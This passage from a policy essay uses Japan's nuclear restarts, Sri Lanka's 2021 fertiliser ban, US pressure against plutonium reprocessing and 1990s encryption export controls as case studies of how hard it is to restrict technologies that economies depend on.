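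However, the substitutes for nuclear power cost more, year after year. Kharecha and Sato (2019) show that fossil-fuel power rose in both countries for the first few years, then declined as renewables grew faster. Japan still had to import almost all the gas, coal and oil it burned. Although the shutdown had seemed bearable in 2012, politicians and companies could therefore promise to reduce these continuing costs by reopening reactors.

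### Japan's slow restarts

Japan's new safety regulator set stricter standards in 2013, and the first reactor to meet them restarted in Kyushu in August 2015. By January 2026, 15 of the 33 reactors that could still operate had restarted, according to The Straits Times' *Japan's TEPCO restarts world's biggest nuclear plant, first for company since Fukushima disaster* (2026). The other 21 of the original 54 reactors will not restart.

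In February 2025 Japan's government removed from its energy plan a commitment to reduce dependence on nuclear power, and called for "maximum" use of it. It wants reactors to supply 20 per cent of electricity by fiscal 2040, compared with less than 10 per cent now. The Japan News' *Restarted Reactor Key Milestone in Japan Energy Policy Aiming to Harness Nuclear Power* (2026) illustrates the pressure from customers with differences in price. Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the reactors that melted down, charges at least 10 per cent more than the power companies around Osaka and in Kyushu, which have restarted more reactors. Hokkaido's power company plans to cut household bills by 11 per cent once its Tomari plant reopens. Supporters of a restart can now tell voters how much they would save, whereas voters could not yet see the costs of closing the reactors when they weighed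 them against the fear of an accident.

On 21 January 2026, TEPCO restarted a reactor for the first time since the disaster. This was unit 6 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear power station, which had been idle for almost fourteen years. An alarm forced TEPCO to stop the reactor within hours, and a second fault interrupted trial generation in March. Commercial operation began on 16 April, according to Kyodo News' *Commercial operation begins at TEPCO's recently rebooted nuclear plant in Japan* (2026).

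Longer-term pressures caused the restart, not the global oil crisis that coincided with it. TEPCO wanted to spend less on fuel, and the government expected new data centres to raise demand for electricity. The governor of Niigata, where the plant stands, had agreed to the restart in November 2025. Shanahan (2026) points out in *Japan switched one reactor back on at the biggest nuclear station ever built* that the reactor was already generating twelve days before the Strait of Hormuz closed on 28 February.

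They have not been enough to restart most of the other reactors. TEPCO expected to reopen unit 7 at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in around 2030, but late construction of a counter-terrorism facility will delay it by more than a year, according to Haberler's *Japonya'da Kaşiwazaki-Kariwa 7. reaktörün faaliyeti bir yıldan fazla gecikecek* (2026). In September 2026 Chubu Electric withdrew its application to restart two reactors at Hamaoka after it was found to have falsified earthquake data, according to *Japan's Nuclear Power Plants in 2026* (2026). Yamaguchi (2026) reports in *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws in Japan's radioactive waste plans* that the cooling pools for spent fuel at three plants, including Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, will be full in five years.

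Japanese governments have favoured restarting reactors since the end of 2012, but the restriction has outlasted the political majority that wanted it. To restart, a reactor needs the regulator's approval and, in practice, the consent of the prefecture's governor, and either can delay it for years. Reversal would be even harder in Germany, because the owners of its closed reactors have been dismantling them.

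### Second thoughts in Belgium and Taiwan

Belgium passed a law in 2003 to close all seven of its reactors by 2025. They supplied about half of its electricity, a larger share than nuclear power supplied in Germany or Japan. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the government decided to keep the two newest reactors running until 2035, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the phase-out law. Five of the seven reactors had still closed by the end of that year.

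Taiwan shut its last reactor, at the Maanshan plant, on 17 May 2025, four days after its legislature voted to let reactors apply for another twenty years of operation. In a referendum that August, about three-quarters of those who voted supported reopening Maanshan if the regulator found it safe. The proposal failed because fewer than the required quarter of the electorate voted for it, but the state power company has continued to study a restart.

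Both countries reconsidered as the closures became imminent or energy became scarce, which fits the idea that dependence becomes apparent late. Neither reversal proves that the country could not have tolerated closure. By the end, Taiwan got only a few per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, and its government also feared a blockade that could stop fuel imports.

### Could anyone have profited from keeping the reactors?

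AI Impacts, a research group that studies how societies respond to powerful technologies, treats nuclear power as a technology that some countries have restricted despite incentives to use it. In its table *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, the group estimates that these countries have forgone $1 billion to $10 billion a year, and lost 1,000 to 10,000 lives, through the restrictions. The German estimates fall within both ranges. Japan's fuel bill was several times the $10 billion upper estimate.

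According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, social norms can hold back a very valuable technology, especially when regulations enforce them. Memorable accidents strengthen such norms. Regulators also have reason to be cautious, because people will blame them for approving a reactor that fails but rarely for the harm done by its replacement. Germany's experience fits this explanation well, because the public feared an accident and few people noticed the deaths from coal.

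But AI Impacts also doubts its own reading, because it is unclear who could have captured the value that these countries gave up. If most of the gain from nuclear power is cleaner air, plant owners cannot charge for that gain, and a government that closes their plants faces no powerful opponent. A rough calculation from the German figures supports this doubt. Jarvis and colleagues assume that a reactor costs about $10 per megawatt-hour to run. At the wholesale price they estimate without the phase-out, the lost 53 terawatt-hours would have earned the owners about $1.9 billion a year above running costs, before fixed costs. This is less than a sixth of the same working paper's $12 billion estimate of the cost to society. The big power companies also owned coal and gas plants, which earned more when the closures raised prices.

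Japan is stronger evidence for AI Impacts' view. The largest measured cost was imported fuel, and power companies knew how much of that cost they could save by restarting reactors. The government supported them for most of the period, yet after fifteen years they have restarted fewer than half of the operable reactors. However, they could pass much of the fuel cost on to customers, which made the closures easier to survive. AI Impacts expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power, so opponents of AI restrictions may have more money at stake than Germany's reactor owners did.

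## Sri Lanka's ban on synthetic fertiliser in 2021

Sri Lanka's government banned imports of synthetic fertiliser in May 2021 and abandoned the ban in less than seven months. The country had almost nothing to use instead, whereas Germany and Japan could turn to other power stations when their reactors stopped.

### How farming came to need imported nitrogen

Rice needs nitrogen to grow, and modern varieties need a lot of it. According to IWMI, a water research institute based in Sri Lanka, scientists bred these varieties on the assumption that farmers would use plenty of chemical fertiliser. In 1962 the government began subsidising fertiliser to persuade rice farmers to switch to them. By the time of the ban, traditional varieties covered less than 1 per cent of the land planted with rice.

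The subsidy continued long after the switch. According to Sunday Observer's *The fertiliser ban that went awry*, the government dropped the subsidy in 1990 because of the cost but restored it four years later. By 2020 rice farmers were getting fertiliser free. Verité Research's *Sri Lanka’s Plunge Into Organic Farming Brings Disaster* reports a July 2021 survey in which three-quarters of farmers relied heavily on chemical fertiliser and only about a tenth used none.

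Sri Lanka imported more than 95 per cent of its synthetic fertiliser because it lacks the cheap natural gas needed to make nitrogen fertiliser. The country spent foreign currency on these imports, but they helped it grow rice it would otherwise have had to import, and tea for export. Tea exports earned about $1.3 billion in 2021.

### Why compost could not fill the gap

Drechsel, Madhuwanthi and colleagues (2025), in *On the feasibility of an agricultural revolution*, give figures that show how little organic sources could have contributed. In a normal year imported urea, a concentrated nitrogen fertiliser, supplied the rice crop with about 65,500 tonnes of nitrogen. Farmers already left most of their rice straw on the fields, so any replacement had to come mainly from compost and manure:

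| Source | Material, tonnes a year | Nitrogen content | Nitrogen, tonnes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compost from municipal stations | 158,568 | 1.5% | 2,379 |
| Compost from registered companies | 67,800 | 1% | 678 |
| Dry dung from intensively reared cattle | 302,102 | 1.55% | 4,683 |
| Dry dung from intensively reared buffalo | 147,369 | 1.55% | 2,284 |
| Total | | | 10,024 |

This is about 15 per cent of the nitrogen that urea had supplied, even if all of it had gone to rice rather than tea or vegetables. Replacing the other 55,500 tonnes of nitrogen would have taken 3.7 million tonnes of municipal compost, 23 times what the stations produced.

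Replacing the nitrogen in a 50-kilogram bag of urea means collecting, transporting and spreading a tonne and a half of this compost. Many farmers tried to make their own during the ban, but 95 per cent of them could not produce the recommended minimum of 5 tonnes a hectare.

The calculation also overstates the value of compost by treating its nitrogen as equivalent to that in urea. Compost releases nutrients slowly, but a rice crop needs them within one season. Even the president of the Lanka Organic Agriculture Movement said that soil needs two or three seasons to develop the necessary microbes.

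Importing organic fertiliser would have defeated the aim of saving foreign currency. A seaweed fertiliser the government ordered from China cost about $5,000 per tonne of nitrogen, compared with about $1,750 for urea. Drechsel and colleagues estimate that using this fertiliser to fill the gap in the rice crop would have cost $272 million a year. Urea for the entire rice crop had cost about $114 million.

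### Kidney disease and foreign currency

Gotabaya Rajapaksa, elected president in November 2019, told parliament in January 2020 that he wanted all farms to use only organic fertiliser within ten years, according to *The politics of glyphosate regulation*. But on 22 April 2021 he announced a ban on importing chemical fertilisers and pesticides, which took effect on 6 May.

The government said the ban was meant to protect public health, especially from a chronic kidney disease of unknown cause that is common in and around the North Central region. Drechsel and colleagues found that studies with control groups had not shown that farm chemicals cause the disease. Nitrate from fertiliser contaminates groundwater in some farming areas, which is a good reason to use less. But uncertain evidence about a regional disease was a weak basis for banning every chemical fertiliser on every crop, even though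 governments may reasonably act before the science is settled, as an American court allowed the Environmental Protection Agency to do over lead.

The pressure on foreign currency explains the timing better. The pandemic had stopped most tourism, an important source of foreign currency, and the government was spending about $400 million a year on fertiliser imports and subsidies. *Reforming Fertilizer Import Policies for Sustainable Intensification of Agricultural Systems* (Weerahewa, Senaratne and Babu, 2021) called relief from this foreign exchange burden the "prime motive". The ban also followed a series of restrictions on food imports. *The ban overkill* (Roy and Weerahewa, 2021), published less than three weeks after the fertiliser regulation, described the series as a "ban wagon".

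The state was also paying about 78 per cent of the cost of imported fertiliser, so widespread use gave the treasury a reason to restrict it.

### From ban to reversal

The regulation was so broad that it also blocked organic fertiliser already on order, according to News 1st's *Gazette banning chemical fertilizer imports legal?* (2021). On 31 July the finance ministry moved the banned fertilisers to a licensing system, as Samaraweera (2021) reported, but the head of the Treasury denied that it was allowing bulk imports of chemical fertiliser. Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes (2026) found in *When an entire country loses access to fertiliser* that imports fell by more than 99 per cent within four months of the ban.

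The government then looked for alternatives to synthetic fertiliser, but rejected the first large Chinese shipment because of concerns about harmful microbes. In October it imported potassium chloride, which it described as organic. Scientists said the government had broken its own ban, according to Business Post's *Sri Lanka imports chemical fertiliser despite ban* (2021).

Farmers protested, and some stopped planting. By November vegetable prices had almost doubled in a few weeks, Swarajya reported. The ministry's top agriculture official conceded that domestic compost could not supply the nitrogen that rice needed, but the minister insisted the ban would stay for rice. The government partially lifted the ban on 20 November, according to IFDC, a fertiliser research organisation. Four days later, under strong pressure from tea and other plantation companies, it allowed imports of chemical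 fertilisers and pesticides again.

The reversal came too late for much of the main rice season, which runs from September to March, and fertiliser remained scarce. The country was short of foreign currency, so importers could not get the bank guarantees they needed, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine helped push world fertiliser prices to record levels. Supplies began to recover only in 2023, after the International Monetary Fund approved a $3 billion loan.

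The government promised farmers 40 billion rupees (about $200 million) for failed harvests and another $149 million in price support for rice farmers, according to Modern Farmer's *Sri Lanka's Organic Experiment Went Very, Very Wrong* (2022). Farmers said this was not enough to cover their losses and debts. The promised total was close to a year's spending on fertiliser, although the government could pay it in rupees.

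### What happened to rice and tea

Sri Lanka's rice harvest fell by 34 per cent, from 5.15 million tonnes in the two seasons before the shortage took full effect to 3.39 million in the next two, according to official statistics in The Morning. Part of the fall came in the minor season of 2022, after the ban had ended, because farmers still could not get enough fertiliser. The harvest rose to 4.51 million tonnes over the following two seasons.

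Estimates of how much rice yields per hectare fell in the main season of 2021–22 vary widely. Official statistics show a fall of 36 per cent. A government research institute asked farmers to compare their last two main-season harvests and estimated a fall of 53 per cent, the figure Sri Lanka's Ministry of Agriculture (2023) reported. According to the Daily Mirror's *Gota’s shift to organic farming led to 50% drop in rice yield*, the institute surveyed farmers in August and September 2022. They were recalling harvests from months earlier, so they may have exaggerated the loss.

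Ghose and colleagues estimated rice yields from satellite images, which don't depend on farmers' memories. After allowing for weather, they put the fall at about 25 per cent. This is the best of the three estimates of the fertiliser ban's effect, but it probably includes some damage from the pesticide ban, which began at the same time. Between 73 and 81 per cent of farmers in one survey reported more insects, weeds and plant disease.

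One study, *The Impact of Chemical Fertilizer Ban on the Paddy Sector*, compared matched farms and found no significant effect on yields or income, and attributed this mainly to the ban's quick reversal. Because this method compares farms with each other, it can miss a loss that all of them shared. I give more weight to the satellite and official figures, which both show a large national fall.

Some popular claims about the ban are doubtful. Modern Farmer writes that rice production fell by 20 per cent within six months, but according to official figures, output for the two seasons up to autumn 2021 was slightly higher than the year before. Modern Farmer also repeats a report that nearly a third of farmland lay unused. But *Fertilizer Import Bans, Agricultural Exports, and Welfare* (Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes, 2023), an earlier version of their research, found that the area under rice had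 not changed.

Tea output fell by 18 per cent, at an estimated cost of $425 million. Drechsel and colleagues attribute the fall to the loss of the subsidy as well as the ban. *Sri Lankan government fertilizer ban policy’s impact on tea exportation* (Alwis, 2025) found that the ban affected exports more than production, perhaps because poorly fertilised bushes give lower-quality tea.

Ghose and colleagues have stronger evidence on exports as a whole. They compared companies whose crops need a lot of fertiliser with other agricultural exporters. The currency crisis hit both groups, so it should not explain much of the difference. A year after the ban, exports from the fertiliser-intensive companies had fallen by 35 per cent relative to the others.

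Sri Lanka imported very little rice before the ban. Afterwards it spent about $450 million on rice imports, and Modern Farmer reports that rice prices rose by nearly 50 per cent. The currency also lost nearly 45 per cent of its value in 2022, which made all imported food more expensive, and no study has cleanly separated this effect on food prices from the ban's.

### Who bore the cost

Ghose and colleagues estimated the cost to the whole country with a model of Sri Lanka's 25 districts in which wages, crop prices and trade respond to the shortage. The average loss was equivalent to 7.3 per cent of income. Farmers lost about 19.5 per cent because they could not move their land into another industry. Workers who could change jobs lost only 0.7 per cent, partly because they no longer paid taxes to subsidise fertiliser.

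The estimated loss depends heavily on how the model represents the ban. The 2023 version put the average loss at only 1.5 per cent. It treated the ban as a rise in transport costs that raised the price of fertiliser from 31 to 58 cents a kilogram and halved its use. The newer version treats it as a near-total limit on imports, which is closer to what happened. But it compares two economies that have fully adjusted, one with fertiliser and one with almost none, whereas the real ban lasted only months.

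It is also unclear whether the ban saved any foreign currency. In the model, the ban reduced agricultural exports by an estimated $596 million, more than the roughly $400 million the government had been spending on fertiliser each year. However, the slides for Ghose, Fraga and Fernandes (2026), in *Trade Policy and Access to Intermediate Inputs*, give import savings of $1.25 billion, which would leave a net gain. That figure seems too high compared with past spending, although fertiliser was much more expensive than usual in 2022.

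### Did the ban bring down the government?

In July 2022 Rajapaksa fled the country and resigned after months of mass protests. The economic crisis behind the protests had begun well before the fertiliser ban, though many foreign commentators blamed the ban for it. Tax cuts in November 2019 and the collapse of tourism in the pandemic had sharply reduced government revenue. The government began banning imports to save foreign currency in March 2020, more than a year before it banned fertiliser. The crisis therefore helped cause the fertiliser ban.

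The mass protests began in March 2022, four months after the ban ended. By then people were queuing for hours for fuel and cooking gas, and power cuts were frequent. In April the government suspended payments on most of its foreign debt. The country could not pay for imported fuel, and the ban could have contributed to that only by using up foreign currency. S&P Global put the country's reserves at $3.1 billion in December 2021, and the rice imports cost an amount equal to about 15 per cent of that.

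The ban probably made the crisis worse and cost Rajapaksa support among farmers. But Sri Lanka had been close to bankruptcy since early 2020 and would very likely have run out of money for fuel anyway.

### Partial cuts and available substitutes

Dependence did not stop Sri Lanka from imposing the ban, but it made the ban very hard to keep. The losses show how harmful it can be to remove an embedded input suddenly, with no substitute ready. They are poor evidence about a gradual phase-out, or even a large partial cut. As with German gas, the damage grows much faster than the shortage. Using the same model, Ghose and colleagues estimated that losing 36 per cent of fertiliser supplies because of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran would reduce rice yields by 4.7 per cent and average income by only 0.2 per cent.

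More time would have helped, but probably not enough for a complete switch. Drechsel and colleagues also considered a transition from 2021 to 2025, with heavy investment in collecting food waste, manure and sewage. Judging by their cost figures, organic sources could then have supplied about half of the nitrogen that rice got from urea. Bhutan did not become fully organic in nearly twenty years of trying, although more than 80 per cent of its farms already used no synthetic chemicals. Sri Lanka's agriculture department now recommends a mix of 70 per cent chemical and 30 per cent organic fertiliser.

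Sri Lanka had restricted widely used farm chemicals before without such losses. In the 1990s it banned two insecticides because many people were using them to poison themselves. The two had made up 60 to 75 per cent of its imports of organophosphates, a major class of insecticide. *Do Targeted Bans of Insecticides to Prevent Deaths from Self-Poisoning* found no resulting fall in farm output. The agriculture ministry coordinated the bans, and farmers could still buy affordable, equally effective insecticides for each crop and pest.

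## Plutonium separation and civilian nuclear energy, 1974 to 1988

As uranium fuel generates power in a reactor, a little of it turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant dissolves the spent fuel in acid and separates the plutonium from the remaining uranium and waste. Power companies can make the plutonium into new reactor fuel, but governments can also use it to make bombs. A tonne of spent fuel from a modern power reactor contains 8 or 9 kilograms of plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, counts 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb.

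Reprocessing therefore has both civilian and military uses. In the 1970s the United States tried to stop it from spreading. Hardly any power stations ran on plutonium then, but several American allies had based their energy plans on it. These allies were defending a technology they expected to need, as China and India later did when they held out for affordable refrigerators.

### Article IV and India's test

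Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination. The article does not mention reprocessing, so governments could disagree about whether the right covered it.

In May 1974, India, which had not joined the treaty, tested a nuclear explosive using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. American policy then changed quickly. In *Statement on Nuclear Policy*, Ford (1976) said that the United States should no longer treat reprocessing as "necessary and inevitable", and that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons must take precedence over economic interests. He asked all countries to avoid exporting reprocessing and enrichment technology for at least three years. But he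 conceded that the United States could not control the technology alone, since it now supplied less than half of the world's reactor exports.

The following April, President Jimmy Carter went further. He indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in the United States and refused federal support for an unfinished plant at Barnwell, South Carolina (Carter 1977, *Presidential Documents*). He also delayed the commercial use of breeder reactors, which produce more plutonium than they consume. Breeders were expected to yield far more energy from each tonne of uranium mined because they make fuel from the common form of uranium, which ordinary reactors mostly cannot burn.

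The United States gave up little, because it had plenty of coal and its reactors ran well on fresh uranium. Other countries could use fresh uranium too, and both presidents offered to supply it. But Ford acknowledged that American enrichment plants, which prepare uranium for reactors, had been unable to take new orders since mid-1974. He also knew that foreign customers feared new controls on contracts they had already signed. A country that gave up plutonium would rely more heavily on the United States, which had just changed the rules.

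### Japan's finished plant at Tokai

Japan had just completed a pilot reprocessing plant at Tokai, north-east of Tokyo. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Costello, 2003), a study of declassified American papers, puts its cost at over $200 million. The State Department acknowledged in a 1980 briefing paper, *US Japanese Negotiations on the Tokai Mura Reprocessing Facility*, that the American government had urged Japan to build it. Japan got 75 per cent of its energy from Middle Eastern oil states and had recently been through the Arab oil embargo of 1973. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called the start of operations at Tokai a "life and death" issue. Ryukichi Imai, an adviser to his government, argued that Japan had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty to get the benefits of Article IV, which Washington now seemed about to deny.

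The Tokai plant had not yet started, so Japan did not depend on it in any ordinary sense. Japan's power stations ran on uranium, and the plutonium from Tokai was for research on breeders and other advanced reactors. The researchers may not have needed Tokai either. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated that a British-supplied reactor nearby could provide enough plutonium for Japan's next breeder, and the United States had no say over that reactor's fuel.

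The United States did have a say over Tokai, which was going to process American-supplied fuel. Under an existing agreement, both governments first had to find that inspectors could effectively monitor the plant. Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977), in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility*, set out the choices. Some involved "coprocessing", which leaves the plutonium mixed with uranium:

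| Condition for starting Tokai | Extra cost to Japan, including debt and interest |
|---|---|
| Run as designed on a limited amount of fuel, while testing better inspection equipment | About $15 million |
| Run as designed on about 70 tonnes of fuel, then carry out a major coprocessing experiment | Up to $241–380 million |
| Use only coprocessing from the start | Up to $243–400 million |

Insisting on coprocessing from the start could therefore have cost Japan more than the plant did. Much of that cost would have come from interest on idle buildings and from the plutonium Japan would have had to do without. If Japan had another source of plutonium, the estimated cost fell to between $57 million and $100 million.

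Coprocessing also offered little protection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission warned that a country with the right equipment might separate the mixture within days. The strictest condition would therefore have angered an ally without making a bomb much harder to build, which gave American negotiators a reason to give way that was unrelated to Japan's dependence.

Mike Mansfield, the new American ambassador in Tokyo, warned that a refusal would do lasting damage to relations, and Kyodo (2003) reports that he persuaded Carter to drop his opposition. In September 1977 the two governments agreed that Tokai could process up to 99 tonnes of American-supplied fuel over an initial two years, enough to yield plutonium for dozens of bombs. According to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Japan agreed to store the plutonium for those two years instead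 of converting it into fuel. It also accepted that plutonium was not yet ready for commercial use in ordinary reactors.

The limit became harder to enforce once the plant was running. By November 1980 Tokai had processed about 79 tonnes, and its next run would take it past the 99-tonne limit. State Department officials feared that forcing the plant to stop partway through the run would seriously harm relations with Japan, so they proposed to allow another 99 tonnes.

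### Europe's refusal

Japanese officials complained, with some justification, that Washington was treating them worse than the Europeans. The American agreement with Euratom, the European nuclear community, gave the United States no veto over reprocessing. A 1978 law required the president to seek one, but the Europeans resisted, and presidents waived the requirement every year until a new agreement took effect in 1996.

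France and Britain already reprocessed fuel and wanted foreign customers, including Japan. West Germany was planning its own large plant, and in 1975 it had agreed to sell Brazil reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing technology. Carter's vice-president, Walter Mondale, told Fukuda that Washington had pressed West Germany and France to take great care over such sales, because plants of this kind were "simply bomb factories".

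France and West Germany made concessions on exports. France announced in December 1976 that it would sign no new contracts to sell reprocessing plants, and West Germany followed in June 1977, although it kept its deal with Brazil. Neither gave up reprocessing at home, and in 1978 Britain approved a large new plant at Windscale. Takeda (2010) treats the dispute over Tokai as part of this wider American attempt to get allies to stop reprocessing.

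Carter also proposed an international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, from uranium mine to waste store. The study, called the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, ran from October 1977 to February 1980. Carter hoped it would find ways to produce nuclear power without giving anyone direct access to bomb material, and his officials wanted Japan to put off major steps towards a second plant until it ended. The participants found no technical fix that would prevent a determined government from misusing civilian technology. They also did not condemn reprocessing, so governments that wanted to continue it could cite the results in their favour.

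Ronald Reagan lifted the restriction on commercial reprocessing in the United States in 1981, but no company began doing it. His administration also adopted a policy of letting Japan reprocess American-supplied fuel, according to the National Security Archive (2018), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. A new agreement took effect in July 1988 and gave Japan advance consent for thirty years, replacing case-by-case decisions. The United States had given up most of its control over Japanese reprocessing eleven years after Carter tried to keep Tokai from opening.

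### South Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan

American pressure worked much better where nobody had yet built a commercial plant. South Korea had arranged to buy one from France but cancelled in early 1976, after American officials warned that the purchase could damage its security partnership with the United States. Taiwan promised the same year to give up reprocessing and later dismantled a small laboratory.

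Pakistan signed a contract with France in 1976 for a plutonium separation plant at Chashma. The United States cut off aid, but Pakistan refused to abandon the project, and France withdrew in 1978 with the plant unfinished. This closed off only one route to a bomb, because Pakistan was also working on enriching uranium. It tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

These cases seem to show that restriction is easier before an industry exists, but South Korea and Taiwan were also unusually exposed to American pressure. Both relied on the United States for protection and nuclear fuel, and Washington suspected both of wanting weapons. They might have given in even if their plants had been finished.

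Japan's economic weight could explain much of why it fared better. Exposure alone cannot explain the difference, because Japan also relied on American forces and uranium. But the United States had more to lose from a quarrel with Japan, one of its most important allies and the second-largest economy in the non-communist world. Takubo and von Hippel (2017), in *Forty years of impasse*, conclude that Carter was unwilling to push the dispute far enough to threaten the alliance.

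Japan's concessions in 1977 are a better test, because one country made them all under the same pressure. Japan insisted on starting its completed reprocessing plant at Tokai, but agreed to postpone a separate plant for converting plutonium into fuel, even though it had already committed money to that plant. It also agreed to make no major moves towards a second reprocessing plant without consulting Washington. This suggests that finished equipment did strengthen resistance. But the effect on the second reprocessing plant was temporary, and by late 1980 a Japanese consortium was preparing to buy land for it.

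Sunk capital was not enough by itself to win a plant government support. Carter refused to support the American plant at Barnwell, although it was well advanced and had more than six times Tokai's potential capacity. Smith and his colleagues noted that the United States did not need Barnwell's plutonium for its reactor research, whereas Japan could claim that it needed Tokai's. Sunk capital seems to have counted for more when a government also believed it would need the plutonium.

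Pakistan's government held out against American pressure, but its plant at Chashma still depended on French equipment and engineers. France could therefore stop the work there, which it could no longer do at Tokai in Japan, where its contractor had already delivered a complete plant.

### What happened to the demand for plutonium

The expected shortage of uranium never came. Prices peaked in the late 1970s and then fell for most of the next two decades, as power companies cancelled reactors and miners developed rich new deposits. Uranium is a small part of the cost of nuclear electricity, so later price rises did not make plutonium fuel competitive. Takubo and von Hippel call Japan's worry about relying on imported uranium "vastly overblown".

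Breeder reactors also disappointed. Most are cooled with liquid sodium, which burns on contact with air. Japan's Monju breeder had a sodium leak and fire in 1995, and in 2016 the government decided to scrap it after it had run for only a few months in total. France closed its large Superphénix breeder in the late 1990s. Russia still operates two large fast reactors, the type used for breeding. Japan's only experimental fast reactor, Joyo, has been idle since 2007, and its operator postponed the restart again in April 2026, according to Jiji Press' *JAEA Postpones Restart of Fast Reactor Joyo Again*.

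Meanwhile Japan accumulated plutonium that it had few ways to use. Carter's advisers had predicted this, according to the National Security Archive's *Proliferation Risks of Japanese Plutonium Surpluses Troubled U.S. Officials for Decades*, which put the stock at 48 tons in 2017. By the IAEA's measure, that was enough for about 6,000 bombs, although much of it was in Britain and France. Japan had a policy against holding excess plutonium, but the Carnegie Endowment (2017), an American think tank, pointed out that plutonium did not count as excess if Japan had any plan to use it, however distant. In July 2018 Japan's Atomic Energy Commission adopted a policy of reducing the stock. The consent's thirty-year term ended that month and the agreement renewed automatically, though either country can now end it with six months' notice.

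Tokai's operator decided in 2014 to scrap the plant because it could not easily meet the safety standards introduced after Fukushima (The Japan Times, 2018). Construction of its planned successor, at Rokkasho in northern Japan, began in 1993 and was supposed to finish in 1997. Tests between 2006 and 2008 revealed problems with turning the liquid waste into glass. The 27th delay came in August 2024, partly because regulators had not finished reviewing the earthquake design (International Panel on Fissile Materials, *Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant delayed until at least 2027*, 2024). Electricity customers pay for these delays (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Rokkasho redux*, 2024).

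The current deadline for completing Rokkasho is the end of March 2027. According to Jiji Press' *Japan Faces Tough Road Ahead over N-Fuel Reprocessing Plant* (2026), Aomori's governor has said that the plant "will definitely be delayed" again, while the national government maintains that the date has not changed. The company plans to separate its first 0.6 tonnes of plutonium between October 2027 and March 2028. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New provisional operation plan for Rokkasho* (2026) gives a target of 3.2 tonnes for the year beginning April 2030, when a neighbouring factory is supposed to make its first fuel, containing 2.0 tonnes of plutonium. Japan's total stock will grow unless it uses more of the plutonium it already has.

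Japan's power stations have run for almost half a century without the large plutonium supply that its planners thought essential. But the country now depends on Rokkasho as somewhere to send spent fuel. Aomori agreed to take the fuel on the understanding that the plant would reprocess it. If Japan gives up the project, the prefecture can ask the power companies to take the fuel back, and they have little room for it. Yamaguchi reports that at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the pool beside the reactor that restarted in 2026 is already 88 per cent full, and the plant's manager warns that power generation will eventually stall without solid plans for spent fuel.

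## United States export controls on encryption in the 1990s

Encryption software scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. It is much harder to restrict than Pakistan's plutonium plant, which France stopped by withdrawing from the project, because anyone with a copy of the software can make more. The United States nevertheless restricted exports of strong encryption for most of the 1990s, then lifted most of its limits in January 2000. Economic dependence does not seem to fully explain this change. Online shopping and banking spread in the same years, but the government was already retreating in 1996, when few people used encryption.

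### What a longer key does

A key is a string of binary digits, or bits. Someone without it can try every possible key until one works, which is called a brute-force search. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many.

Blaze, Diffie and colleagues (1996), in *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security*, estimated how long the search would take on average with the technology of late 1995:

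| Attacker's equipment | 40-bit key | 56-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 of off-the-shelf chips | 12 minutes | 556 days |
| $300,000 of custom chips | 0.18 seconds | 3 hours |
| $300 million of custom chips | 0.0002 seconds | 12 seconds |

At the same speed, the $300 million machine would need nearly 2 million billion years to find a 128-bit key. These figures assume that the attacker has no shortcut. An industry group that opposed the export controls paid for the cryptographers' meeting, but public demonstrations supported their view of 40-bit keys. In the summer of 1995, a French researcher with about 120 workstations broke the 40-bit encryption on a test order to the browser company Netscape in eight days. A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did the same the following January with one $83,000 computer.

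Strong encryption needs barely more computing than weak encryption, so companies had little reason to sell weak encryption except to comply with the law. Computing power was doubling about every 18 months. At that rate, a 40-bit key became 16 times easier to break over six years, so a fixed limit on key length gave users less protection every year.

### Why encryption counted as a weapon

After the Second World War almost all buyers of encryption equipment were governments, so the State Department controlled it as a munition. An exporter needed a licence for each product and customer. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on the decisions. The State Department had no deadline, whereas the Commerce Department, which handled ordinary dual-use goods, had to decide within 120 days and consider whether foreign companies sold an equivalent.

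Treating encryption as a military technology became harder to justify in the 1970s. The government adopted DES, a 56-bit encryption standard, for its own unclassified data in 1977, and academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people agree on a secret key over an open line. Diffie and Landau (2005) point out in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that a system good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer looks the same as one good enough for a top-secret message. Diffie co-invented public-key cryptography and worked for a computer company, so he was not neutral, but the technical point is sound.

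No American law limited encryption within the country, but the export rules still weakened the encryption Americans used. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and selling two versions of a product was expensive. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit encryption in American shops and a 40-bit version on the internet, where foreigners could also download it. According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), far more Americans used the weaker version because it was easier to get.

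Even weak encryption would have made interception harder for the NSA if enough people had used it. Interception equipment must select which messages to record within a fraction of a second, which leaves no time to break a code first. The agency therefore had good reason to delay mass use of encryption, even though senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose access in the long run.

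### From 40 bits to almost no limit

In 1992 the government agreed with the software industry to give quick export approval to mass-market programs with keys of up to 40 bits. The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and thought it was probably a political compromise.

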